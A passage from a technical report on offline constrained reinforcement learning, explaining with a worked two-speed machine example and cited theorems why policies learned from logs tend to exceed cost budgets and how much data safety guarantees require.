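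These experiments used neural networks and measured only rewards, so they don't give an error rate for cost budgets. A table of averages for the two-speed machine would not extrapolate in this way. But a network that estimates costs can extrapolate as badly as one that estimates rewards, and if its errors make rare actions look harmless, the policy will take them.

In another experiment, relevant to deciding when to stop training, Ostrovski and colleagues froze a trained program's policy to generate data and let an exact copy of the program continue training on that data. The copy began with near-optimal performance, but in all except the easiest games it quickly got worse. Someone who could run the copy would see its score fall and go back to an earlier version. In the offline setting, the designer must choose the number of training rounds, the size of the network and the step size for $\lambda$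 without seeing how any version behaves. They can hold back part of the log to compare versions, but the comparison relies on off-policy estimates, which have their own errors.

### Harm done while learning

Online learning also has a serious drawback, because it can cause the harm the budget is meant to limit. In section 2's example, the algorithm chose always fast in each of its first 20 rounds. If the owner had measured the cost in each round with a 200-step trial, those rounds would have caused about 400 breakages, twice as many as a policy exactly at the budget would cause in the same number of steps.

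Overruns during training are common. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) attribute overruns in online methods that reuse old data to exploration that ignores cost and to biased cost estimates. Xu and colleagues note that methods based on a Lagrange multiplier satisfy the constraint only in the long run, with no guarantee during training. Offline training avoids this problem completely because the program doesn't act in the environment while it learns.

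An algorithm can learn online without ever exceeding the budget, but only if the designer supplies a baseline policy already known to be safe. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes how hard it is to meet the constraint early on, when the transition probabilities are unknown. OptPess-LP, the first algorithm to learn efficiently without violating the constraint, requires such a baseline. Its bound on the reward lost during learning is inversely proportional to the margin by which the baseline policy stays under the budget, so halving the margin doubles the bound. The machine's owner could supply the policy that always chooses slow. A designer whose only evidence is a log of ships, some of them badly steered, may have no policy known to be safe.

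Whether a trial is riskier than deploying an untested policy depends on the harm. If a breakage takes a few minutes to repair, a short trial may well do less damage than an untested policy that stays in service for a year. If the harm is a collision between tankers, even one trial may be too many. Refusing to experiment is then the right decision, but the risk now lies in the deployed policy, and its size depends on the log.

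### Rewards need the right order, costs the right level

Offline learning is already difficult without a cost constraint, and Lee and colleagues explain why adding one makes it harder. Reward estimates with the wrong values may still be good enough to improve a policy if they rank the actions correctly. But the constraint compares the estimated cost with a fixed budget, so the cost estimate must be accurate.

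In the machine example, if the planner used the log to estimate the reward for running fast as 1.2 or 5 instead of 2, it would choose the same policy, because fast would still look better and the planner would still use it as much as the budget allowed. But if it estimated the breakage probability as 0.05 instead of 0.1, it would run the machine fast all the time, at twice the permitted cost, even though it had correctly identified fast as the more dangerous action.

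Knowing the right order of actions is not always enough for rewards either. Suppose two machines share one budget and break equally often when they run fast, but running fast earns an extra 3 per step on the first and an extra 1 on the second. The planner should spend the whole budget on the first machine. If errors in the log make the second machine's gain look larger than the first's, the planner will spend the budget on the second, even though it correctly ranks fast above slow on both. The owner then loses reward, but the total cost is unchanged and still within the budget. An error in the breakage rates, however, could push the cost over the limit.

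*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the asymmetry between rewards, which rank the feasible policies, and costs, which determine which policies are feasible. It adds that errors in modelling cost are most dangerous near the threshold, where a small one can turn a safe policy into an unsafe one. A planner that works well in a CMDP will usually choose a policy near the threshold, because whenever the budget limits the reward, the best policy uses all of it.

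### How a search finds the costs that are too low

Errors near the threshold are more likely to make a policy too dangerous than too cautious, because the planner uses the cost estimates to choose its policy and so tends to favour policies whose costs are underestimated. Both outcomes would be equally likely if the planner chose without using the estimates.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, describe the simplest case, in which a program looks for the action with the lowest future cost. If $Q_c(s,a)$ is the true future cost of an action and $\epsilon_a$ is an error that averages zero for each action, then

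$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a\big(Q_c(s,a) + \epsilon_a\big)\Big] \;\le\; \min_a Q_c(s,a).$$

For example, suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 0.5, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 0.4 in three cases out of four, so its average is only 0.45. The program then uses the lower estimate to estimate the cost of the previous state, where it takes another minimum, and the error spreads back to earlier states.

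Gao and colleagues checked for this bias in two established online algorithms. During training, they compared the estimated costs with the true ones, which they obtained by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes. The algorithms consistently and significantly underestimated cost in several environments. Their proposed correction also needs the true cost, which it approximates with costs measured on runs of the current policy. Someone who has only a log can use neither the check nor this form of the correction.

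Many programs keep two separate estimates of future reward and use the lower one to guard against overestimating it. Xu and colleagues do this for rewards but not for costs, because using the lower of two cost estimates would make actions look safer than they are.

A planner that maximises reward within a budget can favour settings whose costs are underestimated, much as a search for the lowest estimated cost does. Suppose ten fast settings all have a true cost of 0.6, which is over the budget of 0.5, but earn more reward than any safe setting. Each has a 20% chance of an estimate below 0.5, and the planner will choose one of them if any estimate falls below the budget. If the errors are independent, the chance of this mistake is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, compared with 20% for a single fast setting. A neural network can represent far more than ten policies, but their errors are not independent,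 so the chance of a mistake grows more slowly with the number of policies than this calculation suggests.

### The plug-in policy for the two-speed machine

The plug-in policy is the one that would be optimal if the estimates from the log were exact. Solving the linear program with those estimates gives this policy. For the two-speed machine, the whole effect can be calculated by hand.

Let $k$ be the number of breakages in the 20 fast steps. The estimated breakage probability is $\hat p = k/20$, so a policy that runs fast a fraction $q$ of the time has an estimated cost of $10 \times (k/20) \times q = kq/2$. The planner picks the largest $q$ that keeps this estimate at or below 0.5, which is $q = 1$ if $k$ is 0 or 1, and $q = 1/k$ otherwise. The true cost is $10 \times 0.1 \times q = q$.

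| Breakages in 20 fast steps | Probability of such a log | Share of fast chosen | Estimated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 or more | 0.04 | 0.2 or less | 0.5 | 0.2 or less |

With probability 0.39, the log contains at most one breakage. The planner then always runs the machine fast, and the true cost is 1.0, twice the budget. With probability 0.29, the log contains exactly two breakages, and the planner finds the best policy. With probability 0.32, the log contains three or more breakages, and the planner's policy is too cautious.

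Averaged over all possible logs, the true cost of the plug-in policy is about 0.63, which is 26% over the budget. The estimate of the breakage probability is unbiased, since it averages exactly 0.1. If the owner had chosen the even mixture before seeing the log, its estimated cost would have averaged 0.5, which is its true cost. The plug-in policy's estimated cost is biased only because the planner uses the same log to choose the policy and to estimate its cost.

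The gap between the true cost and the estimated cost of the chosen policy is $10q(0.1 - \hat p)$. Since $\hat p$ averages 0.1, the average gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[10\,q\,(0.1 - \hat p)\big] = -10\,\mathrm{Cov}(q, \hat p),$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to be high while the other is low. The planner runs the machine fast more often when fast looks safe, so the covariance is negative and the gap is positive. The estimated cost of the chosen policy averages 0.44 and the true cost 0.63, a difference of 0.19.

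Errors of equal size also have unequal effects. One breakage fewer than expected raises the share of fast from 0.5 to 1 and adds 0.5 to the true cost, while one more reduces the share to 0.33 and lowers the true cost by only 0.17. The cautious policies therefore don't offset the dangerous ones.

The plug-in policy earns about 16.3 on average, more than the best feasible policy's 15. Someone who looked only at rewards after deployment would think it was doing well. The extra reward comes from the cases where the logs led it to break the budget.

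A longer log makes the overruns smaller but not rarer. With 200 fast steps instead of 20, the average true cost is only about 5% over the budget, but about 47% of logs still lead to a policy that exceeds it. The planner chooses a policy whose estimated cost equals the budget, so almost half of its errors put the true cost over the budget. Making overruns rare requires a target below the budget, by a margin that depends on how much data there is.

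### Violations that the log does not contain

Rare, serious harms are harder to detect in a log than frequent, minor ones with the same expected cost. Breakages of the machine are fairly frequent, and 20 fast steps usually contain at least one. Suppose instead that each fast step has a 0.001 chance of an accident that costs 100, rather than a 0.1 chance of a breakage that costs 1. Always running fast still has an expected discounted cost of 1.0, and the best policy is still the even mixture. But 98% of logs with 20 fast steps contain no accident, and each of these leads the planner to run the machine fast all the time. Even with 1,000 fast steps, 37% of logs contain no accident.

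If the log contains no costs, every policy appears to meet the budget, however small, and the plug-in policy is the one with the highest estimated reward.

A log may also lack violations because somebody prevented them. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot whose operators stop it whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state has a cost of zero, but without the operators the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. Xue and colleagues call such states safe but infeasible, and argue that existing methods often treat all the states in such a log as equally safe. A program trained on the log may therefore learn to drive at the obstacle, because the log contains no collisions. Collecting more data in the same way would not help, because the operators would keep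 stopping the robot.

The log therefore contains little information about the dangers, partly because the operators who produced it were careful and mostly avoided them. Reckless operators would have recorded more, but nobody should cause accidents to improve a dataset, so the missing knowledge has to come from elsewhere. Xue and colleagues use a language model to turn a written description of the safety constraint into a cost function. Like the manufacturer's upper limit on the breakage rate, this description is an assumption from outside the log, and the policy can only be as safe as the description is accurate.

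### When staying close to the log means staying unsafe

An obvious response to unfamiliar actions is to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, where the log is most informative. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* describes methods based on expected cost as combining this requirement with the budget,

$$J_c(\pi) \le d \qquad \text{and} \qquad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b) \le \epsilon,$$

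where $D$ measures how different the two policies are and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. Xu and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to satisfy both. If the log contains many unsafe actions, a policy that resembles it will take many unsafe actions too.

For example, suppose that the learned policy's share of fast steps must be within 0.2 of the behaviour policy's share. The behaviour policy in the log ran the machine fast 10% of the time, so the highest share allowed is 0.3. The policy with that share is safe, with a cost of 0.3 and a reward of 13, which is 2 less than the budget would permit. Now suppose that the behaviour policy had run the machine fast 90% of the time. The lowest share allowed is then 0.7, so every permitted policy has a true cost of at least 0.7, which is over budget. This second log has 180 fast steps and gives a much better estimate of the breakage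 rate, but the 0.2 limit still excludes every policy that would meet the budget.

*OASIS* (2024) distinguishes "conservative" datasets, where staying close to the data loses reward, from "tempting" ones, where it leads to unsafe behaviour. The paper describes both kinds as common, because the people who collect data rarely have an optimal policy to use.

One remedy is to remove the unsafe runs before training. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), programs that imitated the whole dataset earned high rewards but often exceeded the cost threshold, while programs that imitated only the safe runs stayed below it on every task. Xu and colleagues accept that filtering can make the two constraints compatible, but object that it throws away the highest rewards. An unsafe run may contain a long stretch of safe, high-reward behaviour that a better method could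 combine with safe stretches from other runs.

Filtering can also keep risky runs that were lucky. If the machine runs fast for all ten steps, there is a 35% chance that nothing breaks. A filter that keeps only runs without breakages will keep these lucky runs, and a program that imitates them will learn to run the machine fast all the time. A run's recorded cost is good evidence about the policy behind it only when cost depends mostly on the actions taken rather than on chance.

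### An experiment on random problems

Lee and colleagues tested several of these effects together, on problems small enough to solve exactly. They ran the experiment on 10,000 random CMDPs, each with 50 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a fixed starting state. Each action in each state could lead to four randomly chosen states. The only reward was 1 for reaching a goal, which they placed in the state hardest to reach from the start. One action never had a cost, which guaranteed that a feasible policy existed, and the other three had random costs between 0 and 1.

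The budget was a weighted average cost of 0.1 per step, which corresponds to an expected discounted cost of 2.0. For each problem, they built two behaviour policies, one with a true cost of 0.09, just within the budget, and one with a true cost of 0.11, just over it. Both achieved about 90% of the optimal policy's advantage over random choice in reaching the goal. The logs contained between 10 and 2,000 trajectories of at most 50 steps each, so the smallest had at most 500 steps to cover 200 state-action pairs.

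They compared five methods. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions. The plug-in method fits a CMDP to the log and solves it by linear programming. C-SPIBB adds a penalty on cost to an existing offline method that keeps to the behaviour policy where the log has little data. Their own method, COptiDICE, optimises the occupancy measure with a penalty for departing from the log. They tested two versions of it. The simpler one keeps the estimated cost within the budget, and the full one does the same for an upper bound on the cost.

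| Method | Behaviour policy within budget (0.09) | Behaviour policy over budget (0.11) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Approaches the behaviour policy as the log grows | Over budget |
| Plug-in | Far over budget on very small logs, and earns no more than the behaviour policy | Over budget |
| C-SPIBB | Earns more than the behaviour policy and keeps the budget better than plug-in, but not reliably | Over budget |
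| COptiDICE, estimated cost | Similar to C-SPIBB | Over budget |
| COptiDICE, upper bound on cost | Keeps the budget much more strictly, and earns more than plug-in and C-SPIBB | Generally within budget, but earns less on very small logs |

The plug-in result shows the same problem as the machine example, on a larger scale. Lee and colleagues explain that the method exploits state-action pairs with little data in the log, so its policy behaves very differently in the real problem than in the fitted one. The method used no neural networks and solved the linear program exactly, so exploiting errors in the estimates was enough to break the budget.

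Staying close to the logged data helped when the behaviour policy was safe, though not enough, and failed when the behaviour policy was unsafe. The failure is surprising because the unsafe policy exceeded the budget by only 10%, and every problem had an action with zero cost.

Lee and colleagues also tested budgets from 0.08 to 0.12 on the same logs. The full version of COptiDICE still met the constraint, while the other methods had most trouble with the lowest budgets. When they mixed trajectories from both behaviour policies in a ratio of four to one, the results followed whichever policy had produced most of the log. When the behaviour policy used only the action without cost, no method could improve on it, because the log contained no alternative to learn from. The methods did improve on the behaviour policy when the log contained two actions, and improved more when it contained three.

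This evidence comes from the paper that proposed the winning method, and random problems with 50 states are very different from a shipping lane. The reported costs are also means over the 10,000 problems. A method whose mean cost is below 0.1 may exceed the budget in many of them, and someone with one log and one policy to deploy needs to know how often that happens.

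## How much data does a safety guarantee need?

The amount of data needed depends on how strict the guarantee is. Approximate satisfaction lets the true cost $J_c(\pi)$ exceed the budget $d$ by at most a small error $\epsilon$, which the designer picks in advance. Zero violation requires $J_c(\pi) \le d$. Both kinds of guarantee hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of the log, so even a method with a zero-violation guarantee may return a policy that exceeds the budget for some logs.

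More data does not turn approximate satisfaction of the budget into zero violation. The plug-in policy for the two-speed machine is chosen so that its estimated cost equals the budget of 0.5. The table shows its results for logs of three sizes.

| Fast steps in the log | Logs that lead to a policy over budget | Average true cost of those policies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% | 1.00 |
| 200 | 47% | 0.62 |
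| 2,000 | 49% | 0.53 |

With a hundred times as much data, the average overrun falls from 0.5 to 0.03, but overruns become slightly more common. The share of logs that lead to an overrun stays below half mainly because in some logs exactly 10% of the fast steps caused a breakage, which produces the right policy. This happens in 29% of logs with 20 fast steps but only 3% of logs with 2,000.

### A margin needs slack

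To make overruns rare, the planner has to aim below the budget. With 200 fast steps and a target of 0.325, only 3% of logs produce a policy that exceeds the true budget of 0.5. With 2,000 fast steps, a target of 0.445 keeps that share below 5%. Ten times the data allows a margin about a third as large, because estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number of records.

No fixed target works when the log contains 20 fast steps. In 12% of these logs nothing breaks, so every policy has an estimated cost of 0 and meets any target. The margin must therefore depend on how much data the log contains. One way to do this is to use an upper confidence limit on the breakage rate instead of the estimate.

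A margin also requires a policy that can meet the lower target. If the slow action caused a breakage in 4% of steps, the safest policy would cost 0.4. That would leave a slack of only 0.1, and no policy could reach a target of 0.325.

Even when there is enough slack, the margin costs reward. Let $\zeta$ be the slack, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so that no policy earns more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. Mixing the best feasible policy with a share $m/\zeta$ of the safest policy keeps the expected cost at least $m$ below the budget and loses at most

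$$\frac{m}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

of reward. To be sure of losing no more than $\epsilon$, the designer can afford a margin of only $\epsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, and the cost estimates must be accurate to within about that margin.

### The price of zero violation

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out what this accuracy costs. They assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action, as often as the learner asks. Coverage is then not a problem, which separates the price of zero violation from the price of learning from a log. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of queries needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best reward grows as

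$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2} \;\text{ if the cost may exceed the budget by } \epsilon, \qquad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\zeta^2} \;\text{ for zero violation}.$$

Replacing $\epsilon$ in the first expression with the smaller error $\epsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$ gives the second. Both leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they describe how the data requirement grows but can't be used to calculate how many records are needed.

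The approximate version is no harder than learning without a constraint, because the first expression doesn't contain the slack and is also the known rate for ordinary MDPs. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues loosens the constraint slightly when it plans, so that an estimation error does not exclude the best policy. For zero violation, it tightens the constraint instead. The amount of data required then grows by a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$, which is 400 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and a slack of 0.5, and 40,000 for a slack of 0.05.

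They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this data requirement in the worst case. The proof uses $SA + 1$ nearly identical problems. In each, the process reaches one of many states and stays there with a probability that depends on the action. One problem is the reference, and each of the others changes this probability for a single state-action pair. To know which policies are feasible, an algorithm must detect any such change, which requires sampling every pair many times.

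The lower bound for learning with a simulator also applies to offline learning. A simulator can be used to produce a log by querying state-action pairs at random, so a method that needed fewer records from such a log than the bound requires would contradict the bound.

These results concern algorithms that are both safe and close to the best reward. Safety alone may need no data. If the machine's owner knows that running it slowly never causes a breakage, they can always run it slowly. They need data to earn more reward than this without exceeding the budget.

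### The price of learning from a log

An offline learner cannot choose which pairs to sample, so the number of records it needs also depends on coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that any offline algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\min\{SA,\; S+K\}\; C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2}$$

records in the worst case, where $K$ is the number of budgets and $C^*$ is the concentrability coefficient of an optimal policy. The minimum is the largest number of state-action pairs that some optimal policy needs to use. Their definition of $C^*$ takes this into account by limiting the sum of the ratios between the policy's visits and the log's, as well as the largest ratio. For the machine, $C^*$ is 5.

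Halving $\epsilon$ quadruples the amount of data required, and doubling $C^*$ doubles it. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000 if $\epsilon$ stays the same. But this change in $\gamma$ also makes the maximum possible discounted totals of reward and cost ten times as large. If $\epsilon$ grows in proportion, the amount of data required is multiplied by only 10.

The earlier lower bound for offline learning without constraints has $S$ where this one has the minimum. By this measure, adding one budget to a problem with thousands of states barely increases the data needed, though adding thousands of budgets could increase it a lot. Chen and colleagues state their theorem for eight or more constraints. The earlier bound still applies to a single budget, because a problem without constraints is the same as one with a budget that no policy can exceed.

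Their proof shows why many constraints can require more data. In each copy of a small decision problem, the learner can take a safe action that earns nothing, or choose among many pairs of actions. Within each pair, action $a$ is either slightly good or slightly bad, and the learner doesn't know which. Action $b$ always loses half as much as $a$ could gain. The constraints allow $a$ no more often than $b$, and cap both at a low probability. The learner would need only one good action without the constraints, but under them the best policy uses every pair whose $a$ is good, so the learner must identify them all. If the log is too short, a very large number of answers fit it almost equally well, and any algorithm either loses reward or breaks the constraints in some of these problems.

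Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves zero violation, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from a number of records that grows as

$$\frac{\min\{SA,\; S+K\}\; C^*}{\varphi^2\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varphi = (1-\gamma)\zeta$ is the average slack per step. They describe the algorithm as optimal up to a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but this is true only if we treat $\varphi$ as a constant. Their abstract leaves out the factor $1/\varphi^2$, which is 400 for the machine. The result for simulators suggests that this factor comes from requiring zero violation, not from a weakness in the algorithm. In terms of $\zeta$, the requirement contains $1/((1-\gamma)^6\zeta^2\epsilon^2)$, which is only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ more than the lower bound for zero violation with a simulator.

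### Why zero violation needs slack

Without the Slater condition, no offline algorithm can guarantee zero violation on every problem. Chen and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any number of records $N$, there is a problem with a single constraint and a concentrability coefficient of at most $C$ on which the expected violation is at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\; \sqrt{\frac{S\,C}{(1-\gamma)^3 N}}\right\}.$$

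This violation shrinks as the log grows, but it doesn't reach zero. The proof again relies on problems that the log cannot tell apart.

Suppose a machine has two settings with the same reward. One breaks in 5% of steps and the other in 6%, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Each breakage has a cost of 1. With a budget of 0.5 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the only feasible policy is to always use the better setting, which has an expected discounted cost of exactly 0.5. If the log contains 100 steps of each setting, the one with fewer recorded breakages is the worse one almost four times in ten. Choosing it gives an expected cost of 0.6. Mixing the settings doesn't help, because every mixture costs more than 0.5. If the budget were 0.7, either setting would be safe, so the learner wouldn't need to know which was better.

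The theorem still allows zero violation in some problems without slack. With a budget of 0, always running the two-speed machine slow is feasible but leaves no slack, and an owner who already knows that running slow is harmless can safely choose it. The owner can't learn this from the log, which can only record that running slow has not caused a breakage so far.

Papers often call the Slater condition mild because a designer can satisfy it by loosening the threshold, which Le and colleagues suggest increasing "by a tiny amount". This is reasonable if the aim is approximate satisfaction. But if the original budget was a legal limit, a policy that is guaranteed to meet the looser one may still break the law. A smaller slack also requires more data wherever the number of records needed contains a factor of $1/\varphi^2$. Cutting the slack from 0.1 to 0.01 then multiplies that number by 100.

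### From covering every policy to covering one

The earliest of these guarantees, from Le and colleagues, required a log that covers everything any policy might do. For each number of steps, they divide the probability of reaching a state and taking an action by the frequency of that pair in the log, and take the largest ratio any policies can produce, even if the learner switches policies at every step. Their coefficient $\beta$ averages these largest ratios over time. For the machine, $\beta$ is 10, because some policy always runs it fast, and it runs fast only 10% of the time in the log.

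Their theorem bounds the cost of the returned policy $\hat\pi$, with high probability, by

$$J_c(\hat\pi) \le d + \frac{2(\bar V + \omega)}{B} + \frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}}\left(\sqrt{\beta}\,\epsilon + \frac{2\gamma^{k/2}\,\bar V}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\right).$$

Here $B$ is a cap on the Lagrange multiplier, $\omega$ is the remaining error at which the algorithm stops adjusting the multiplier, and $k$ is the number of rounds of regression. The statistical error $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of records. The constant $\bar V$ is $\bar C + B\bar G$, where $\bar C$ and $\bar G$ are upper limits on the main objective and the constraint cost.

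Le and colleagues conclude that the violation becomes small when $B$ and $k$ are large and $\epsilon$ is small. But with $\bar V$ defined as above, the term $2\bar V/B$ is always at least $2\bar G$. The conclusion would follow if $\bar V$ in that term stood for the limit on the main objective alone, which is probably what they intended.

The factor in front of the last bracket is the same as in their error bound for FQE, $\sqrt{0.9}/0.1^{1.5}$, which is about 30 at $\gamma = 0.9$. To keep the machine's statistical term below 0.05, a tenth of the budget, $\epsilon$ must be about 0.0005. The number of records needed is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, and $1/\epsilon^2$ is 3.6 million before multiplying by $\bar V^4$ and other factors. But when a plug-in planner with a log of 20,000 steps, 2,000 of them fast, goes over the budget, it does so by only about 0.03. The theorem has to cover much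 harder problems than this one, and it is of little use for deciding how much data to collect.

Some form of coverage is unavoidable. Le and colleagues mention the "combination lock", a chain of states in which only the right action at each step leads onward. A behaviour policy that picks between two actions at random gets through 20 steps about once in a million runs. *A Tutorial* (2025) presents a related result for problems in which $d_f$ numerical features describe each state-action pair. Data that vary in all of these features are usually enough for ordinary prediction, but offline learning over $H$ steps may still need on the order of $(d_f/2)^H$ samples, or about 95 trillion for 10 features and 20 steps. Theorems therefore assume concentrability, which concerns the states and actions that policies reach.

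Hong, Li and Tewari relax this requirement in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They consider only fixed policies from a chosen set, and they replace the largest ratio with the average squared ratio over the log, which is never larger. Suppose a policy visits some pair 1% of the time and the log contains it only 0.01% of the time, while the two match closely elsewhere. The largest ratio is 100, but the average squared ratio is only about 2.

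Their bound on the number of records also grows more slowly with the horizon, as $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ instead of the $1/(1-\gamma)^{10}$ they attribute to the earlier result. At $\gamma = 0.9$, these terms differ by a factor of a million. But their bound also contains $1/\varphi^2$, which the earlier one doesn't, so a small slack $\varphi$ can cancel much of the gain. With a tightened threshold, their algorithm achieves zero violation with the same order of records.

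Hong and colleagues still need the log to cover every candidate policy, because each multiplier update uses the current policy's estimated cost. In the machine example, the alternating method selects the always-fast policy in each of its first 20 rounds, so the log has to cover that policy even though the final answer is a mixture.

An algorithm can avoid this by searching over occupancy measures and rejecting those that the log does not cover. Chen and colleagues had already done this in 2022 for problems whose states and actions can be listed in a table. They limit the ratio of how often the policy visits each state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the log, so it is enough for the log to cover one optimal policy. They also assume that some policy within this limit has an expected cost strictly below the budget, so in effect the log must cover such a policy as well as an optimal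 one.

*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) shows that data covering a single policy is also enough in large problems whose transition probabilities are linear in known features. The number of records its algorithm needs grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, whereas an earlier algorithm for the unconstrained version needed $1/\epsilon^4$. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) extends the approach to general families of functions, such as neural networks. With $n$ records, the learned policy's reward and constraint errors, measured as averages per step, are at most on the order of $C^*/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithms, so the policy may still violate the constraints slightly.

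| Guarantee | What the log must cover | What the functions must be able to represent | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Every sequence of policies | The result of every regression round | Approximate |
| Chen and colleagues | One optimal policy, and one with slack | Nothing, since they use tables | Zero violation |
| Hong and colleagues | Every candidate policy | The values of every candidate policy | Approximate, or zero violation with a tightened threshold |
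| Ko and colleagues | One optimal policy | The values of every candidate policy | Approximate |

The weaker condition on the log therefore comes with a strong condition on the functions. Ko and colleagues show that the condition on the functions can't simply be dropped. In one of their examples, the chosen families contain an optimal policy, its occupancy measure and the optimal values for every possible multiplier, but the procedure can still return a suboptimal policy. They leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough.

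A more recent result for rewards alone supports the same conclusion. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) constructs a problem with $2m$ states of two hidden types. As long as no state appears twice in the log, the learner has at most one record about any state. Getting within 1/4 of the best expected reward takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ or $1/\Delta^2$ samples, whichever is smaller, where $\Delta$ is another parameter of the construction. Constrained learning has the same difficulty, because it includes problems where the budget is too large to restrict the policy.

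These are worst cases, and poor coverage need not lead to violations. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* retrained its method on only the 20% of runs with the lowest cost, and the resulting policies stayed within the threshold on every task tested, though they usually earned less reward. The selected runs still included some violations to learn from.

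### What the log cannot tell the designer

In the offline setting, the designer cannot collect more records and must instead use these theorems to work out how small an error the available records support. This calculation requires the concentrability coefficient and the slack, neither of which is in the log.

The coefficient $C^*$ depends on how often an optimal policy would visit each state, which isn't known before learning. Ko and colleagues assume that the designer knows an upper limit on it. Setting this limit too high weakens the guarantee, while setting it too low rules out the best policies. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, a limit that is too low can also cause the learned policy to exceed the cost budget, by up to the difference in reward between an optimal policy and the best policy the limit allows.

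Chen and colleagues therefore propose starting with a low guess and doubling it. After each run, the algorithm checks that the solution is close to a valid occupancy measure and that the policy appears safe. It stops when two successive solutions pass and the reward has almost stopped rising. If the estimates for the machine were exact, a guess of 2 would allow the fast action 20% of the time and earn 12. A guess of 4 would earn 14, and guesses of 8 and 16 would both earn 15, so the search would end there. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy is safe and the final guess is at most four times $C^*$. But the checks also use logged data, and higher guesses need more of it, so a short log may run out before the search ends.

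Coverage of all policies is easier to bound if the data collectors deliberately randomised their actions. Le and colleagues show that $\beta$ is at most $L \times M$ if the behaviour policy takes every action with probability greater than $1/M$ and no policy can make any state more than $L$ times as likely as it is in the log. A designer can check $M$ against recorded action probabilities, but needs some knowledge of the dynamics to find $L$.

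The slack is also unknown, since it depends on the true cost of the safest policy. Vaswani and colleagues can estimate it to within a factor of 2, but only by querying the simulator further. Chen and colleagues assume that the designer already knows a suitable value, as do Hong and colleagues.

If the behaviour policy stayed under the budget, the designer can use the log to set a lower limit on the slack, because estimating that policy's cost requires no correction for a change of policy. The machine's log has two breakages in 200 steps. An exact calculation gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.031 breakages per step, or a discounted cost of 0.31, so the slack is at least 0.19 with the same confidence. The true slack is 0.5, and using 0.19 instead multiplies the $1/\varphi^2$ factor by about seven. If the behaviour policy was over budget, this method gives no limit, and the designer needs a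 safe policy from another source, such as an action known to be harmless.

Most of these theorems also assume that the records are drawn independently, but real logs consist of consecutive steps, and a ship's position now is close to its position a minute ago. Chen and colleagues extend their guarantee to a single long run, but the number of records in their bound grows with the square of the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the process's state barely depends on where it started. For a mixing time of 100 steps, that is a factor of 10,000. They don't prove that so many records are necessary, but a designer who counts every minute of a voyage as an independent observation will overestimate how strong a guarantee the log supports.

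## How do offline algorithms try to stay within the budget?

The earliest offline algorithm follows the alternating method for known dynamics but uses estimates from the log instead of true values. Later algorithms add caution in different ways. Some make the cost estimate more pessimistic, some treat unfamiliar actions as unsafe, some imitate only certain logged runs, and some replace the budget with a stricter constraint.

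### Alternating updates on logged data

Le and colleagues keep the game between a policy and a Lagrange multiplier, but use only calculations that can be done with the logged data. In this report's notation, each round goes as follows.

1. Train a policy on the single reward $r - \lambda c$ with fitted Q iteration. This works like FQE, except that the target assumes the best next action: $y_i = r_i - \lambda c_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(s'_i, a')$.
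2. Estimate the new policy's expected reward and cost with FQE.
3. Average the estimates and the prices over all rounds so far. The average policy is a mixed policy, which draws one trained policy per run.
4. Train another policy against the average price, and estimate its reward and cost too.
5. Compare the value of the Lagrangian for that policy with the lowest value that any permitted price gives the average policy. If the gap is at most $\omega$, stop and return the average policy.
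6. Otherwise, update the price and start again.

The update multiplies the price instead of adding to it. With one budget, a cap $B$ on the price and an estimated overrun of $z_t = \hat J_c(\pi_t) - d$, it is

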